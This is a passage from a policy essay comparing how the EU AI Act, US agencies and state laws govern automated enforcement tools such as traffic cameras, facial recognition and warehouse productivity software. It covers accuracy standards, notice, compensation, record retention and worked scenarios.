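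American federal agencies mostly approve their own AI tools. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) considers several kinds of central oversight, from a public register of AI systems to a licence that an agency would need before using one. Karanicolas favours an oversight body with technical experts, enough independence to resist pressure to cut costs, and the power to enforce its standards. Karanicolas wrote the report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure.

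*Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, recommends that agencies assess risks, train staff and consult the people affected. It doesn't propose a new oversight body, licensing or any bans, and agencies don't have to follow its recommendations.

States can set stricter rules for cities, as Iowa did with a 2024 law that requires cities to get a permit from the state's transportation department for their speed cameras and justify the location. Approving a camera once is far less work than approving every face search, though supporters of wide use may worry about delay. Permits also ease the concern that cities choose sites for revenue, because the department that approves the sites doesn't keep the fines.

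### What accuracy the machine must show

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and their makers to state how accurate they are, but it sets no minimum level of accuracy. Karanicolas finds a similar gap in American policy, which lacks clear performance standards and working definitions of words such as "fair" and "safe". California requires an independent laboratory to calibrate its speed cameras every year, but calibrating a radar is much easier than testing whether software can tell a phone from a wallet.

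An accuracy standard should apply to the penalties people receive as well as the software's flags. In 2024, reviewers removed about 2.6 million flags from Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras before the state issued 114,000 fines. If all those flags were false, reviewers could let through at most 1,140 false flags, or about one in 2,300, to keep wrong fines to 1% of the total. This may be achievable because several people check each image before the state issues a fine, but a legislature shouldn't assume it is.

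A simple rule would require independent checks of a random sample of fines, including ones nobody challenged, and suspend the system if more than 1% were wrong. Supporters of wide use should accept some such limit, because wrongful fines weaken deterrence. But it barely addresses the objections of people who oppose perfect enforcement.

Karanicolas also wants agencies to plan from the start how they would retire a failing system. Otherwise an agency that has spent millions on software and dismissed the staff who used to do the work may feel unable to turn the software off. The White House budget office adopted a version of this idea in April 2025, when it told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to stop using any that didn't meet the office's minimum requirements.

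### What the accused is told

The Administrative Conference of the United States recommends that agencies tell people when an algorithm "provided a meaningful basis" for an investigation, audit or prosecution. It also recommends that agencies list such tools on their websites, with the sources of their data. The AI Act will go further for high-risk systems by giving people a right to an explanation of the system's role in decisions that seriously affect them.

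To contest a machine's finding, people need to know what it was based on. If a tax agency tells a café owner only that software selected her for an audit, she doesn't know whether her cash sales, her staff costs or a typing error triggered it, so she can't explain the figures that looked suspicious.

Agencies may object that such details teach offenders how to avoid detection. Karanicolas proposes that an agency withhold information only if disclosure would clearly harm the administration of justice and that harm would outweigh the public's interest in knowing. This test should let the café owner see the figures that led to her audit, while the agency keeps secret the exact score that triggers an audit.

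The EU's Platform Work Directive gives rights to people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Only a person, not software, may decide to suspend a worker's account or end their work. The company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and if the worker asks for a review, it must answer within two weeks.

Most of these workers don't have the new rights yet. The directive covers an estimated 43 million people, but only four of the 27 member states wrote it into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), written the day before the deadline, lists Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted the required laws.

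### Who answers for mistakes

A company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. These fines may deter careless companies, but the money doesn't go to people the software wrongly accuses. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, but abandoned it in 2025.

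Under the Platform Work Directive, an app company whose decision infringes a worker's rights must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. The ladder proposed for reports by AI agents is weaker in this respect because it leaves open who would pay for a false report.

Governments could also compensate people automatically for wrongful camera fines. If 1% of Queensland's 114,000 fines were wrong and the state paid each of those drivers A$100 on top of a refund, the compensation would cost A$114,000 a year, which is tiny for a program of that size. Drivers would get something for the trouble of appealing, and the agency would have a small financial reason to find its own mistakes. But it would still need independent checks, because it would pay only for mistakes that somebody discovered.

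### How long records last and who else may use them

Due-process advocates want records to last long enough for people to challenge a penalty, while opponents of perfect enforcement want the state to delete them before it finds another use for them. California's speed-camera law largely satisfies both. Cities have five business days to destroy images that show no violation, but they can keep the evidence for a ticket until 60 days after the case ends. The law also bans facial recognition with these cameras and restricts other uses of the images.

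Sixty days may be too short a time to keep records when the machine is at fault. The search for drivers affected by the fault in England's motorway cameras covers cases going back to 2019. An agency could delete the photograph but keep the speed, the posted limit, the time and the software version for several years. These records would be enough to identify many mistaken fines without keeping a picture of who was in the car.

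Other rules set minimum periods for keeping data. The AI Act will generally require organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. California's employment rules require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This helps workers prove discrimination but leaves employers with a long record of workers' behaviour.

Records of lawful journeys can also reveal a lot about people. The AI Act Service Desk says number-plate readers fall outside the high-risk list because they identify vehicles, but acknowledges that the data can later be used to reconstruct someone's movements. A police force that keeps every plate reading for a year could look up who parked near a union meeting or an abortion clinic.

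### A fine for using a phone

Suppose a camera photographs a woman holding her phone while her car is stopped in a traffic jam. She gets a fine, although she says she was only moving the phone off her lap.

In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk duties would not protect a driver fined for using her phone, even after December 2027. She would have to rely on data-protection law and her country's traffic law. California's speed-camera law wouldn't help her either, because it doesn't authorise cameras to issue fines for phone use. The Administrative Conference's advice is for federal agencies, which don't issue ordinary traffic fines.

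All three camps could still support much the same procedure. A person should check the photograph before the agency issues the fine, the woman should be able to see the photograph, and an appeal should be quick and inexpensive.

A supporter of wide AI enforcement could argue for fining a driver who uses her phone while stopped in traffic, because a ban with no exceptions is easier to follow and drivers who pick up a phone in traffic often keep using it when the cars move. An opponent of perfect enforcement could reply that she endangered almost nobody. A legislature could compromise by requiring a warning when the car is stationary and a fine when it is moving, since the camera system already records the speed.

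### Looking for wanted people in a crowd

Suppose police want to scan 50,000 football supporters at a stadium for 300 people with outstanding arrest warrants. In the EU, they couldn't put all 300 on the watchlist. A murder suspect might qualify, but someone who missed a court date over shoplifting wouldn't. The police would need approval in advance, and they could use the system only to confirm the identity of specifically targeted people. They couldn't take action with legal consequences against someone based on a match alone.

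The error rate only partly explains these limits. London's police had about one false alert for every 310,000 faces, so a similar system at the stadium might falsely flag one person every six matches of this size. The stronger reason is that the system has to scan at least 49,700 people whom the police have no reason to look for. This supports opponents of perfect enforcement, who worry about a state that can find anyone. Supporters of wide use can fairly object that some people wanted for burglary or assault will walk past a camera that could have identified them.

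The Act is more lenient when police use facial recognition after a crime to compare a picture of an unknown person with a database. It classifies this use as high-risk, and police will generally need approval within 48 hours. They won't need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence. That exception seems to cover the kind of search that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams for a watch theft he didn't commit.

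Due-process advocates should find this backwards, because a false match at the stadium will usually delay someone by a few minutes, while one from a database search may lead to an arrest at home days later. The Act will still forbid the police to arrest someone based solely on a match, but a detective could satisfy that rule with weak additional evidence, such as a witness who picks the same lookalike from a set of photographs. A better rule would require evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance, such as phone records or a fingerprint.

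### A warehouse worker dismissed by software

Suppose warehouse software dismisses a packer because she scanned fewer than 100 items an hour for three shifts. Her scanner was broken, but the software recorded only the number of scans.

The Platform Work Directive would protect a warehouse packer only if she found the job through a digital platform, so a courier who delivers the parcels through an app could have stronger rights than she does. Article 22 of the EU's data-protection law may entitle her to have a person reconsider a dismissal decided entirely by software. From December 2027, the warehouse's software should also count as high-risk under the AI Act. The AI Act Service Desk gives the similar example of a tutoring website that suspends, then permanently removes, teachers whose performance scores stay low. It considers this termination, which includes any decision that deprives workers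 of continued engagement.

However, the high-risk duties generally won't apply to software on the market before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. An employer that buys the program before then may be able to keep using it for years without those duties applying.

A 2021 California law requires large warehouses to tell workers about their quotas and bans quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the toilet. A worker who believes a quota has done this can request 90 days of her own speed data. From January 2027, the state's privacy rules will require many businesses to tell workers before software makes important decisions about them and to explain, if asked, how the software made them.

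In 2025 California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying its restrictions were too broad and would cover even harmless tools. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as discipline and dismissal. It also bans discriminatory uses, but it doesn't require a person to make the decision.

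In most of the United States, employers can generally dismiss people without a good reason, so a manager who carefully reviewed the packer's case and learned about her broken scanner could still dismiss her. Since 2021, New York City has required large fast-food chains to have a good reason, such as misconduct or poor performance, to dismiss a worker. If warehouses had to meet the same standard, the employer would need to show that the packer had really worked too slowly, and the record of her broken scanner would be evidence in her favour.
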